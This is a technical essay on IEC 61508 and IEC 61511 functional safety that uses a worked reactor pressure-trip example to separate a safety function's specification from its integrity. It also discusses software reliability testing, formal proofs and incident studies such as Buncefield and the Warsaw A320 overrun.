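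The link between rigour and the number is a bigger weakness. Lundteigen says the rules are meant to keep the effect of systematic faults negligible relative to the SIL. The reactor's hardware already accounts for 0.0044 of the permitted failure probability of 0.005. If engineers included programming errors in the same total, those errors could cause failure on no more than about 0.0006 of demands, or roughly one in 1,700. Engineers who follow the SIL 2 techniques may well meet that limit, but following the techniques is not evidence that they have met it.

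### Can anyone measure a software failure probability?

Software has no failure rate in the way a valve does, but it can have a probability of failure because the demands on it vary. If pressure rises fast enough to trigger the programmer's filter in one upset out of a hundred, the SIF fails on one demand in a hundred, a probability of 0.01. Some engineers consider such a probability meaningless because the program always responds the same way to the same pressure curve, but the curve differs from one demand to the next. The harder problem is measuring the probability when it is very small.

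Two papers from 1993 set out the limits of testing. Butler and Finelli, of NASA, wrote *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and Littlewood and Strigini, of City University in London, wrote *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. The arithmetic behind both is short. If a program fails on a fraction p of demands, the chance that it survives n independent test demands is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true fraction is below p, testers need enough failure-free demands to bring that chance down to 0.05. A similar formula applies to hours of running. For the upper limit of each SIL band this gives:

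| SIL | PFDavg limit | Failure-free test demands | Hourly limit | Failure-free running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 29 | 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| 2 | 0.01 | 299 | 10⁻⁶ | 342 years |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2,995 | 10⁻⁷ | 3,420 years |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 29,956 | 10⁻⁸ | 34,200 years |

An informative annex in Part 7 of IEC 61508 gives nearly the same figures for demands, rounded to 30, 300, 3,000 and 30,000. A simulator could run enough demands to cover the low-demand column. The reactor's 0.0006 would take about 5,000 failure-free demands, or three and a half days at a minute each. The hourly column is out of reach, and civil aviation requires 10⁻⁹ per hour for catastrophic failures, which is ten times lower than the last row.

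Littlewood and Strigini also put the argument in Bayesian form, in which an assessor revises an initial belief as evidence arrives. An assessor who begins with no view of the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure should give the program a probability of t ÷ (t + s) of surviving another s hours. After a thousand hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another thousand is one half, and the probability of surviving another million is about one in a thousand. An assessor who concludes from a feasible amount of testing that the rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour must have believed nearly that before the test began.

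Butler and Finelli ruled out two ways around this. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling rate of failures as programmers fix bugs, also need too much testing at such levels of reliability. Having separate teams write several versions and letting them vote works only if the versions fail independently, and testers can't establish that without the same impossible amount of testing. Knight and Leveson (1986) had already run 27 independently written versions of one program on a million test cases and found that the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

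These arguments concern testing alone, and none of them shows that a very low failure probability is impossible. Much of the later work is about how to count other evidence, such as a careful design or a proof. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, examined how an assessor's remaining doubt affects a claim. If the assessor has a doubt x about the claim, the safe assumption is that the program always fails if the claim is false. The probability of failure is then at most x + (1 − x) × y, where y is the claimed figure. For the reactor's program to stay within 0.0006 given a claim of 0.0001, the doubt must be no more than about 0.0005. The assessor would have to be 99.95% confident, which few people can honestly say they are about a piece of software.

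*Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) combines failure-free operation with a prior probability that the program has no faults. Suppose an assessor gives the reactor's program a 90% chance of being fault-free and assumes the worst about the other 10%. About 65 failure-free demands then bring the probability of failure on the next demand down to 0.0006. An assessor who starts with no view, treating every failure probability as equally likely, needs about 1,700 to reach the same figure. The 90% has to come from the quality of the development work, and there is no agreed way to convert that quality into a probability.

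Littlewood and Rushby (2012) applied a similar idea to systems with two channels. Suppose the reactor's main logic unit fails on one demand in 100, and a much simpler back-up has one chance in 100 of containing any fault. The probability that both fail on a demand is then at most 0.0001. This bound doesn't assume that the channels fail independently, because whether the back-up is perfect is a fixed fact that doesn't depend on the demand. But if an assessor is unsure of both figures, a single mistake, such as a misunderstanding of the reactor, may make both too optimistic.

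The 1993 results therefore still hold for testing alone, and the more modest the probability claimed for software, the easier it is to defend. For a trip like the reactor's, the obstacle is making the tests valid, not running enough of them. The simulated upsets must resemble real ones and occur in the same proportions, someone must know the correct response to each, and the program must not change afterwards.

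### What IEC 61508 gives for a proof

A mathematical proof can cover all the demands, while testing only samples them. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2024) sets out how developers can use such proofs in 61508-3-2, a technical specification that supplements Part 3 on software. IEC explains that the methods recommended in Part 3 do not by themselves rule out run-time failures, for example, and that mathematical techniques can rule out many types.

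The central idea is the assurance point, which consists of two items, such as a specification and a program, and a property of the pair that someone can formally prove. For the reactor, the specification might require the program to send the closing command within half a second of any reading of 40 bar or more, and the property would be that every possible run of the program does so. Attempting this proof would immediately expose the programmer's filter, because the program breaks the requirement when the reading rises fast. Further proofs can connect the specification to the design, and the source code to the object code that the processor runs.

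Some of these techniques work automatically. In abstract interpretation, a tool analyses a simplified version of all the program's states. The tool is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it is false, but it may fail to confirm a property that does hold. IEC also concedes that a complete proof can be too complex to write out and have an assessor check reliably. The assessor may then have to trust the tool that produced it.

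Developers need a formal safety requirements specification before they can prove anything about the program. Neither a proof nor a test can show that the trip point in that specification is right.

IEC gives no probability for a successful proof. It states that assurance points increase confidence that the software meets the requirements of its SIL, and so increase its systematic capability. Formal methods get even less credit in the design table that Lundteigen reproduces, where designers must pick at least one method from a list and a checklist is enough. An engineer who proves the reactor's program correct can therefore argue for a higher systematic capability, but the calculated PFDavg stays at 0.0044 because that calculation leaves out programming errors.

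## Where do the standards themselves let the two halves run together?

A programming error lowers the integrity of the reactor's SIF, although the PFDavg calculation doesn't include it. It is less clear whether a wrong trip point lowers integrity too. The trip point is part of the functional requirement, but IEC 61511 counts mistakes in the SRS among the causes of systematic failure, which belongs to integrity. The standards also differ in how they lay out the two kinds of requirement, and some items belong to both however they are arranged.

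### Two clauses, two specifications, one list

The American standard ISA-84.01, *Application of Safety Instrumented Systems for the Process Industries* (1996), divides the two halves most plainly. Its clause on developing the safety requirements specification (SRS) has consecutive subclauses headed "Safety functional requirements" and "Safety integrity requirements". The first edition of IEC 61508 makes the same division. Part 4, which contains the definitions, splits the SRS into a safety functions requirements specification, which holds the precise details of the functions, and a safety integrity requirements specification. The second edition has a single clause for the SRS, under a heading that names the specification as a whole.

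IEC 61511 condenses the first four parts of IEC 61508 into a single part and merges the separate lists of functional and integrity requirements into one. The first edition, in the Bureau of Indian Standards reprint, still defines a safety integrity requirements specification and calls it "one part" of the safety requirements specification, but it does not define the other part. Clause 10.3.1 lists 27 items without separating the two kinds of requirement.

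Elsewhere, the same text separates the two. Under its scope clause, engineers identify both the functional requirements and the integrity requirements for each SIF, and safety planning has to cover both. But the text defines a SIF as a safety function "with a specified safety integrity level", which combines the two again. Under this definition, a pressure trip without a specified SIL isn't a SIF, though it may be a good safety function.

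The 2016 edition changes the definitions of process safety time and safety integrity but keeps a single list, which now has 29 items by Marszal's count.

### Sorting the 27 items

An item is functional if it describes the protective action or when the action must happen, and it concerns integrity if it affects how likely the action is. On that basis the first edition's list sorts like this:

| Where it belongs | Items in clause 10.3.1 |
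|---|---|
| Functional (15) | the safety functions needed; the safe state; safe states that are dangerous in combination; measurements and trip points; output actions and what counts as success; logic and permissives; manual shutdown; tripping by applying or removing power; reset; start-up and restart; interfaces with other systems; plant modes and the functions each needs; bypasses; dangerous combinations of outputs; normal and abnormal modes of the plant and its procedures |
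| Integrity (3) | common cause failures; repair time; extremes of temperature, vibration and other environmental conditions |
| Both (9) | sources and rate of demands; proof-test interval; response time; SIL and mode of operation; spurious trip rate; failure modes and the response to them; action on a detected fault; application software; surviving a major accident |

Another engineer might put a few of these in different rows. For example, tripping by removing power describes what the SIF does, but it also means that a blackout counts as a safe failure instead of a dangerous one. The SIL is purely about integrity and is in the last row only because it shares an item with the mode of operation.

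Response time looks like a functional requirement, since it is part of what the SIF must do, but it also determines which slow valves count as failed. Suppose a quarter of the channel's hidden failures are cases where the valve still closes but takes between 5 and 9 seconds. If the SRS requires 5 seconds, these are all dangerous failures, and PFDavg with yearly tests is 0.0044. If the SRS allows 9 seconds, which still stops the pressure at 49 bar, they count as successes, and PFDavg drops to 0.0033 with no change to the valve.

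**Demands.** Engineers use the demand rate to calculate the SIL. The sources of demand affect the function, because lost cooling and excess feed may raise the pressure at different speeds and the trip has to cope with the fastest. They can also affect integrity in a way that the rate doesn't show. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text, IEC warns that a control system failure may cause a demand and that the same cause may disable similar equipment in the SIF. Suppose one reactor upset in 50 starts when solidified material blocks the pressure connections of both systems. The control system admits too much feed, the SIF's sensor reads too low, and the valve stays open. These upsets cause 0.002 ruptures a year, four times the frequency the owners tolerate. A calculation that treats demands and failures as independent would still give 0.0044. IEC accepts that engineers may not recognise such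 a link until they have designed the system, and that they will then have to reconsider both the SIF and its integrity requirement.

**Proof-test interval.** Under clause 10.3.1, the designers are told the interval in advance. Under clause 16, the plant sets the test frequency from the PFDavg calculation, which engineers can't finish until they have a design. The two clauses are compatible if the SRS states an interval that the plant can manage and the calculation then shows whether a design meets its target with it. If the reactor runs for two years between shutdowns, the single channel has a PFDavg of 0.0088 and misses the target of 0.005. To test every year, technicians would have to stroke the valve while the plant runs, so the designers would need a bypass line around it and an alarm to show when the bypass is open. The integrity figure would therefore lead to new functional requirements.

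IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 define mode of operation differently. In the first edition of IEC 61508, low demand mode means no more than one demand a year and no more than twice the frequency of proof tests. The reactor, with 0.1 demands a year and a yearly test, meets both limits. If the plant tested the SIF only every 25 years, twice the test frequency would be 0.08 a year, and the same SIF would move to high demand mode, where engineers state integrity as failures per hour. IEC 61511 instead defines the mode by what happens if the SIF fails. In demand mode, a failed SIF is dangerous only if the process or its control system also fails, whereas in continuous mode the SIF's failure is enough to create the hazard. By that definition, the reactor's SIF stays in demand mode whatever the test schedule. In a note, however, IEC advises analysts to use the hourly scale once demands come more than once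 a year, so the demand rate still matters.

IEC 61511 ties functional and integrity requirements together in its rules for detected faults. Suppose diagnostics find a dangerous fault in the reactor's only pressure sensor. How the plant responds is a functional matter, but it also affects PFDavg, because a fault that technicians repair quickly contributes little to it. If the plant keeps running, technicians must finish the repair within the time assumed in the PFDavg calculation, and if they don't, the plant must take the action that the SRS specifies. If that action depends on an operator closing a valve in response to an alarm, the alarm becomes part of the safety instrumented system. The SRS must then state how reliable the operator is, and the calculation must include that figure.

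For functions in continuous mode, a note goes further. If some combination of a subsystem's outputs could directly cause the hazardous event, engineers should treat the detection of dangerous faults in that subsystem as a separate SIF. Engineers normally add fault detection to improve a function's integrity, but here it becomes a second function, which by the definition of a SIF needs its own SIL.

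The **spurious trip rate** is a frequency, like many integrity requirements, but it counts safe failures, which PFDavg leaves out. A SIF that shut the reactor down every week for no reason could still have a very low PFDavg. Lowering one figure often raises the other. Suppose the reactor has two pressure sensors, each with one false trip in 20 years and an average probability of 0.002 of a hidden dangerous failure. If either sensor can close the valve, false trips come once in 10 years, and the probability that both sensors have failed is about 0.000005, provided they fail independently. If both sensors have to agree, false trips almost disappear, but a hidden failure in either one disables the protection, and the probability of that is 0.004, twice the figure for a single sensor. The choice between these rules is part of the logic, which is in the functional row of the table.

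The last two items are easier to explain. IEC requires developers to derive the software requirements from the SRS and the chosen architecture. If the designers add a second sensor to reach the minimum fault tolerance, the program needs a rule for readings that disagree, which nobody could have written before the designers decided on two sensors. The item on surviving a major accident covers, for example, how long a valve must keep working in a fire. The length of time is functional, and the fire is one of the conditions under which the SIF must be dependable.

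### "Required" and "specified"

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, as Fowler quotes it, defines integrity as the probability of performing the "specified" safety functions. By this definition, if the SRS wrongly sets the trip at 47 bar and the SIF trips there, the SIF's integrity is unimpaired even if the vessel bursts.

The list of causes of systematic failure leads to the opposite answer. In the Bureau of Indian Standards reprint, the first example is human error in the safety requirements specification, so a wrong specification lowers integrity.

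The older texts had less of a problem because they used the word "required". IEC used it in a December 1997 draft of Part 4 and kept it in the edition published a year later. *IEC 61508 (Definitions)*, a lecture slide by Chris Johnson of the University of Glasgow, quotes the same wording, and the 2003 edition of IEC 61511 has it too. The reactor requires a function that keeps the pressure below 50 bar. A trip at 47 bar doesn't do that in a fast upset, so under the old wording its integrity is poor. IEC replaced the 1998 edition in April 2010, and the foreword to the new edition calls it a technical revision but does not discuss the change of word.

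The choice between "specified" and "required" can change the result a lot. Suppose the pressure rises at the full 1 bar per second in one upset out of ten. The 47 bar trip has a PFDavg of 0.0044 when measured against the specified function, which puts it in the SIL 2 band. Against the required function, it fails on every fast upset and on 0.0044 of the others, or about 0.104 of all demands, which is too high for any SIL.

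Even so, the old wording was never applied strictly. A note to the 1998 definition says the definition focuses on how reliably the system performs its safety functions. The target failure measure, which engineers calculate against, refers to the "design function", and another note in the same edition refers to the "specified safety function". IEC also defines an error as a discrepancy from the "true, specified or theoretically correct value". A setting of 47 bar matches the specified value but is seriously different from any correct value. The 2010 wording may therefore only have matched the definition to what engineers were already calculating.

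The definition of failure raises a similar problem. IEC defines failure as the termination of an ability to perform a required function, but a trip set at 47 bar never had that ability. The 1997 draft handles this by allowing a fault to exist without an earlier failure, and it gives a design fault as an example. In other respects the wrong setting is a typical systematic failure, which anyone can reproduce by simulating a fast upset.

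The two positions can be partly reconciled, because engineers who follow IEC 61508 specify a function more than once. In the 2010 edition, Part 1 covers the overall safety requirements in clause 7.5, their allocation in 7.6 and the system's SRS in 7.10. Suppose the overall requirements state that the feed must stop in time to keep the vessel below 50 bar. If "specified" refers to these requirements, a SIF with a 47 bar trip does not perform the specified function, and the error in the SRS counts against integrity. But a mistake in the hazard analysis doesn't count against integrity on either reading of "specified", because both documents would repeat it.

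If the wording were "required", the integrity figure would have to include the chance that the hazard analysis is wrong, and nobody has failure rates for hazard analyses. According to a note in the 2003 text, IEC defines the SIL numerically for a more modest purpose, to give an objective target for comparing alternative designs. "Specified" gives engineers a figure they can calculate, provided they remember that it doesn't cover errors in the specification.

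### The limit that reliability can't raise

Fowler wants analysts to start by working out the risk that would remain if safety functions never failed. This risk, which he calls the minimum achievable risk, depends only on what the functions do and how well they do it. He expects it to be above zero because there will always be some hazardous situations that the functions can't fully control. The difference between the minimum achievable risk and the risk without any protection is the greatest possible risk reduction, δR(max).

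Real functions also fail, in two ways. A function may not act when it should, which loses part of the risk reduction, δR(l). It may also act at the wrong time or in the wrong way, which adds a new risk, δR(c). Fowler's equation for the actual risk reduction is

δR(act) = δR(max) − δR(c) − δR(l)

Integrity affects only the two terms that are subtracted. In this version of the reactor example, one upset in 500 is too fast even for a working valve, and the valve closing when it shouldn't causes another 0.0001 ruptures a year. The second column shows the 47 bar trip, for which one upset in ten is too fast.

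| Ruptures a year | 40 bar trip | 47 bar trip |
|---|---|---|
| Without the SIF | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| With a SIF that never fails | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| Greatest possible reduction | 0.0998 | 0.09 |
| Added by wrong operation | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Added by failure to act (PFDavg 0.0044) | 0.00044 | 0.0004 |
| Actual reduction | 0.09926 | 0.0895 |
| Remaining | 0.00074 | 0.0105 |

The owners tolerate 0.0005 ruptures a year. The 40 bar trip exceeds that rate, but better integrity can fix it. Subtracting the 0.0002 and the 0.0001 leaves 0.0002 for failures to act, which means a PFDavg of 0.002. The single channel reaches that if technicians test it about every five and a half months. No integrity target would be enough for the 47 bar trip, because even a perfect SIF would leave 0.01 ruptures a year, twenty times what the owners tolerate. Fowler concludes that engineers can't determine the tolerable failure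 rates in isolation from the risk reduction that the functions have to provide.

Engineers can also add a safety function so that each one can be less reliable. Under a note in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a SIL 2 system and a SIL 1 system can together meet a need for SIL 3. If the owners wanted the risk ten times lower, they could keep the feed valve and add an independent SIF that vents the reactor, with a PFDavg of 0.1 or slightly less. This works only for upsets that at least one of the two can control.

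To choose a SIL, Fowler combines function and integrity again, because estimating separately how often a function will be ineffective, fail to act or act wrongly takes more detail than engineers usually have at that stage. He uses one probability for all three and treats it as IEC's target failure measure, from which engineers read off the SIL. For the reactor, this probability is 0.005, of which 0.002 covers upsets too fast for the valve and 0.001 covers wrong operation, leaving 0.002 for failures to act, as before.

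The arithmetic is correct, but IEC probably doesn't mean the same thing by the target failure measure. The 1998 definition makes it the probability of failing to perform the design function. A valve that closes in 5 seconds as designed has performed its design function even if the pressure rises too fast for it. Engineers who follow that definition could allocate the whole 0.005 to failures of sensors, logic and valves, and leave nothing for upsets that the function can't control.

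Fowler's main complaint is about transport standards. In a 2015 paper, which he summarises in the later one, he compared rail and aviation standards with some simple principles from IEC 61508. He found that in some cases they were "wholly inadequate", because they concentrated on the reliability of safety-related systems and not enough on how much risk those systems could remove. An analysis confined to failures could show that every part of an air traffic control system is dependable without showing that the system keeps aircraft far enough apart when it works. Going by his summary, the comparison covers what the standards require and doesn't show that railways or air traffic are less safe as a result.

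A defender of the transport standards could reply that other documents specify what a signalling or air traffic system must do, so safety analysts can take the function as given and study its failures. This is a fair answer for a signalling principle that has kept trains apart for decades, because the operating record is evidence that the function works. It is weaker for new or heavily modified systems, the subject of Fowler's 2022 paper, because they have no such record.

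### What the division is still good for

Nine of the 27 items belong to both halves, so the division is a poor way to file requirements. It is more useful as two questions about the same SIF. The first is whether it would protect the reactor if it worked every time, and the second is how often it will fail to work. Evidence for the first comes from chemistry, the strength of the vessel and the speed of the pressure rise, while evidence for the second comes from failure records, tests and the quality of the engineering work. Few people know both subjects well, and IEC addresses the clause on hazard assessment to process engineers, hazard specialists and safety managers as well as instrument engineers.

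The two questions are especially useful when the plant changes. Under a note in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, engineers should review changes to the process and its control system for their effect on the "nature or frequency" of demands. A larger feed pump that makes the pressure rise twice as fast changes neither the target nor the calculated PFDavg, so engineers who reviewed only integrity would approve it. But the faster rise uses up the whole margin, and the engineers have to lower the trip point or fit a faster valve.

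Now suppose the plant keeps the old feed pump but fits a less reliable cooling pump, so upsets happen twice as often. The trip point and the response time are still right, but the single channel with yearly tests no longer meets the target. Lowering the trip point would not help, so the plant has to test about twice as often or install a second channel.

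## Which half is at fault when protection fails?

Accident records could show whether engineers more often get the function wrong or its integrity. People usually quote a figure from *Out of control* (2003), a booklet by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) on why control systems go wrong. HSE analysed 34 incidents and traced 44% of them mainly to an inadequate specification.

### The 34 incidents

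HSE sorted the incidents by the phase of the system's life in which the primary cause arose. Brazendale (1995), in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector*, gives the exact shares for this study by his employer, and the counts follow from them:

| Phase of the primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44.1% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20.6% | 7 |
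| Design and implementation | 14.7% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 14.7% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 5.9% | 2 |

HSE describes 12 of the incidents in detail and summarises the other 22, according to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*. HSE says on its page that the booklet is meant to raise awareness through case studies of obvious, preventable defects. Incidents chosen for that purpose probably include more avoidable mistakes, and fewer valves that simply wore out, than a random sample would.

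Brazendale warns that the sample is too small for the results to be statistically significant. Even if HSE had drawn the 34 incidents at random, the 95% confidence interval for the specification share would run from about 29% to 61%. The analysis also dates from 1995, before IEC had published IEC 61508 or IEC 61511, so it can't show how well engineers do when they follow those standards. HSE nevertheless left it unchanged in the 2003 edition and considers the findings still valid. Finally, the incidents involve control systems in general. A control system failure often creates the demand for protection, which is different from the protection failing when needed.

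The 15 specification cases don't all concern the functional requirement. According to Brazendale, in some nobody had analysed the equipment's hazards thoroughly enough, and in others nobody had assessed what a critical failure of the control system would mean for the specification. Poor hazard analysis can lead to a wrong trip point or a wrong SIL, and an overlooked failure mode concerns both what the system should do and how dependable it is.

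HSE's classification scheme lists the functional specification and the integrity specification as separate entries under the first phase, and Hodgins (2024) reproduces the scheme in *Design and implementation of safety systems*. But Brazendale's chart, FMLink and Hodgins all give a single share for the phase, so the 44% doesn't show how often engineers specified the wrong function.

The table's other rows narrow the range. A mistake in design, installation, operation or maintenance is a fault of integrity if the specification is right, and 12 of the 34 incidents were of this kind. Changes after commissioning could be faults of either kind. For example, fitting a larger feed pump can make the reactor's trip point wrong, but a programmer's slip during an update doesn't affect the requirement. So a wrong functional requirement was the primary cause of at most 22 incidents, and the published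 shares set no lower limit.

The scheme also has no category for equipment that wears out, so an analyst would have to file a seized valve under maintenance, or perhaps design. Hodgins, who works for the instrument maker Endress+Hauser, cites HSE's analysis as showing that most failures came from systematic errors rather than from the equipment. But the scheme's categories are all human activities, so almost any set of incidents would give that result.

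Other writers have changed the figures in retelling them. ProcessOnline's *How functional safety helps to save lives* reports 37 incidents, more than 60% of them due to inadequate specification. That percentage may be the total for all causes that arose before the systems entered service, which is 22 of 34, or 65%. Hodgins describes the 44% as cases of incorrect equipment for the application, a much narrower category than inadequate specification.

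HSE meant to produce something better. Bowell, Cleland and Emmet (2002), in *Learning from incidents involving electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, outline a seven-month project to classify incidents by the phases of IEC 61508. HSE would then work with companies to gather anonymised data on a large number of incidents. The three expected some disagreement over causes, since an engineer and a usability expert might assess the same incident differently and both be right. The edition HSE published a year later still had the original 34 incidents.

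### Spacecraft software and plant assessments

Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory studied a larger set of cases in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (1993), which covers the software errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. She classed 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo as safety-related because their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. These errors most commonly arose because the documented requirements differed from what the spacecraft needed to work, or because developers had misunderstood how the software connected to the rest of the system.

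The reactor's 47 bar trip is this kind of error, because the documented requirement differs from the one the plant needs. But Lutz's figures cover only software errors that engineers caught before launch, so they show what developers get wrong, which may not be what causes accidents. Integration tests are also better than a plant's proof test at exposing such errors, because engineers run the software together with the equipment it controls, while a technician doing a proof test applies pressure with a hand pump and doesn't run the reaction.

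The pattern was different after launch. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski studied how software requirements changed after critical in-flight anomalies on seven spacecraft, including Galileo. The existing requirements had rarely been incorrect. Engineers mostly added new ones to handle rare events or to compensate for hardware failures and limitations. The study was small, but it suggests that once a system is in service, the typical fault in its specification is a missing requirement. For the reactor, that would be an SRS whose 40 bar figure is right for normal operation but which omits start-up, so a reviewer checking it line by line would find no error.

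For process plants, there are opinions from experienced people but few counts. Vande Capelle's *Why Is It so Difficult to Learn From Someone Else's Mistakes?* (2013) lists the ten failings he met most often while training more than 1,500 people for the safety-system maker HIMA. The first is hazard identification, which he says many companies treat as a formality. He also finds that people take a SIL and a PFDavg to express the safety they have achieved, when these are only a small part of the requirements. Keswick's *Safety Instrumented System Functional Safety Assessment Experiences* (2019), written by an independent assessor of IEC 61511 projects, gives examples that include missing safety plans, unclear responsibilities and contractors whose competence nobody had checked. These management failures can damage both the function and its integrity.

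### Weight on both wheels

One case from the chapter *Control* of *What Went Wrong?*, a collection of process-plant accidents, is clearer than the statistics. If the pressure in a plant's firefighting water supply fell, an alarm sounded and people made another supply available. Then someone isolated the supply by mistake, and pressure trapped in the line kept the alarm silent although no water was available. The designers had wanted to know whether water was available but had asked for an alarm that detected low pressure, so a more dependable pressure switch would not have helped.

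The best-known case of this kind is the Lufthansa Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in heavy rain on 14 September 1993, ran off the end of the runway and hit an earth bank. Two of the 70 people on board died. The aircraft had ground spoilers, which rise from the wings after landing to remove lift and press the wheels onto the runway, and thrust reversers, which turn the engines' thrust forward. Both are dangerous in flight, so the designers made them depend on evidence that the aircraft was on the ground. The spoilers would deploy if both main landing gear legs carried enough weight, or if the wheels were turning at 72 knots or more. The reversers needed weight on both legs.

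The crew expected gusts and a crosswind, so they flew faster than usual and banked slightly. The right leg touched down about nine seconds before the left. The wheels did not spin up fast enough on the wet runway to meet the speed condition. For those nine seconds the aircraft had neither spoilers nor reverse thrust, and it used about 750 m of a 2,800 m runway.

The sensors and the logic worked as specified. The designers needed to detect that the aircraft had landed, and they specified weight on both legs or fast-turning wheels as the test. That test is correct on nearly every landing, just as the 47 bar trip works in nearly every upset.

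It is a little harsh to call the specification wrong, though, because a looser condition would have helped at Warsaw but also made it easier for the devices to deploy in the air. Two years earlier, a thrust reverser had deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand, and all 223 people on board died. The designers had to use one condition to guard against both deployment in flight and delayed deployment on landing. The Polish investigators blamed the accident mainly on the crew's decisions and treated the design of the braking logic as a contributing factor. An analyst who had to name one primary cause, as in HSE's scheme, might well not have counted Warsaw as a specification error.

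### A missing padlock and a missing wire

The safety function at Buncefield, an oil depot north of London, was the right one, but it failed when needed. Early on 11 December 2005, a pipeline was filling a tank with petrol when the level gauge stuck, so the control room saw a steady level while the tank kept filling. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow but did not. Petrol overflowed for more than 20 minutes, and the vapour exploded. Vande Capelle reports 43 people injured and 2,000 evacuated.

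The switch failed because it was fitted without a padlock, not because it had worn out. The padlock was needed to hold the switch's test lever in its working position, but the people who fitted the switch thought it was there to prevent tampering and left it off. The lever dropped, and the switch could no longer respond to a high level. The gauge had also stuck 14 times since the end of August, so the depot was relying on the switch far more than anyone had planned.

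Brazendale reports a less famous case from HSE's booklet. A gas valve on a computer-controlled reactor opened by itself, the waste gas vent line ruptured, and noxious gas escaped. Investigators found that nobody had commanded the valve to open and that the valve worked correctly. They traced the fault to the card that drove it. The installer had omitted a ground connection for one bit of the card's address, so the card responded to messages meant for a different card. The fault affected two valves and had been there for six years before a particular combination of plant states triggered it.

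The integrity half was at fault in both accidents. But neither fault would have appeared in a PFDavg calculation, which uses the failure rates of correctly installed equipment. A second level switch at Buncefield, fitted by the same people with the same misunderstanding, would have failed too. The missing step was a check of the installed equipment. After the gas release, HSE likewise recommended thorough inspections and functional tests, signed off by the technician.

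Brazendale uses the gas release to support a stronger claim, that no amount of testing at the end will find a specification error or a failure to carry out the design intent. The claim holds for a wrong specification if the testers work from it. It doesn't fit his own example very well, because HSE lists an inadequate pre-delivery inspection among the contributing factors, and a better inspection could have found the missing connection.

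### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that reliability and safety are different properties and that neither guarantees the other. Reliability is the probability that something does what its specification requires, for a given time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from accidents, and it is a property of the whole system. Nobody can tell whether a plant is safe by examining one of its valves, because the plant's safety depends on what the valve is connected to and when it opens.

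One of her examples, from the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz, resembles the reactor in this account. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of cooling water to its condenser. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred, the computer should leave everything as it was and sound an alarm. The computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil when it had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so it held the water at a low flow. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents went into the atmosphere, even though every component had met its specification.

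Unreliable equipment can also be safe, like a trip that often shuts the feed for no reason. Reliability and safety sometimes conflict. Leveson points out that a stronger tank bursts less often but at a higher pressure, so it does more damage. She concludes that analysts should study how a system's parts interact as well as how they fail. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* has a chapter on safety-guided design that uses an industrial robot as its worked example, and the book also compares her method of hazard analysis with traditional ones.

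People who defend integrity levels accept much of this. Ron Bell, who led HSE's work on control systems and chaired IEC's working group on functional safety, calls systematic and common cause failures the limiting factor on safety integrity. He defends integrity levels because a higher SIL brings stricter recommendations on engineering work as well as a lower numerical target. Brazendale also warns of "the numbers game". To claim SIL 3 or SIL 4 under the 1995 draft of IEC 61508, designers needed components with wide previous use and accurate failure data, as well as a calculation from parts.

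That is a good answer for mistakes in carrying out a specification, such as the missing wire, but a weaker one for mistakes in the specification itself. Bell notes that building a second channel with a different technology or programming language may not help, since most mistakes are in the specification. Two teams given an SRS that says 47 bar will write different programs that both trip at 47 bar. The SIL also can't determine how carefully analysts do the hazard analysis, because they choose the SIL on the basis of that analysis. A team that underestimates a hazard will get a low SIL, and with it looser recommendations for everything that follows.

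Leveson's argument is less persuasive as a reason to care less about integrity. She is right that a plant can be safe without reliable protection, most simply if it has no serious hazard, and IEC also advises removing hazards before adding safety functions. But once a reactor's owners depend on a trip, the vessel will burst ten times as often if the trip fails on one demand in 20 instead of one in 200. At Buncefield, a working switch would very probably have prevented the explosion.

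### Where the effort should go

These records can't settle which half causes more accidents. They do give reason to doubt that a low PFDavg means a plant is well protected, since most of the failures they document lie outside that calculation. They don't justify spending less on hardware, though. If worn-out equipment causes few accidents, that may be partly because engineers calculate failure rates, add spare channels and test every year, and cutting that work could lead to more accidents.

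A rough calculation can compare reviewing the reactor's SRS with testing its hardware more often. Suppose one SRS in twenty contains an error as bad as the 47 bar trip, which fails on a tenth of demands even when the equipment works. Averaged over many plants, such errors add 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005, to the probability of failure on demand, slightly more than the 0.0044 from hardware. A review that catches half of them reduces the probability by 0.0025. Testing the hardware twice as often reduces it by 0.0022 and costs money every year. The comparison depends heavily on the one-in-twenty figure, which nobody has measured. If the true figure is one in two hundred, extra testing reduces the probability about nine times as much as the review.

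IEC 61511 requires at least one independent functional safety assessment before start-up. Keswick recommends doing the first as soon as the SRS exists, when he estimates that the assessor has about ten key documents to read besides the drawings. By the last stage before start-up there are at least 35, plus test records for every function. He finds that projects often leave the assessment far too late, which leads to surprise changes and costly rework. For example, an assessor might find that the reactor needs a valve that closes in two seconds when a slower one has already been installed.

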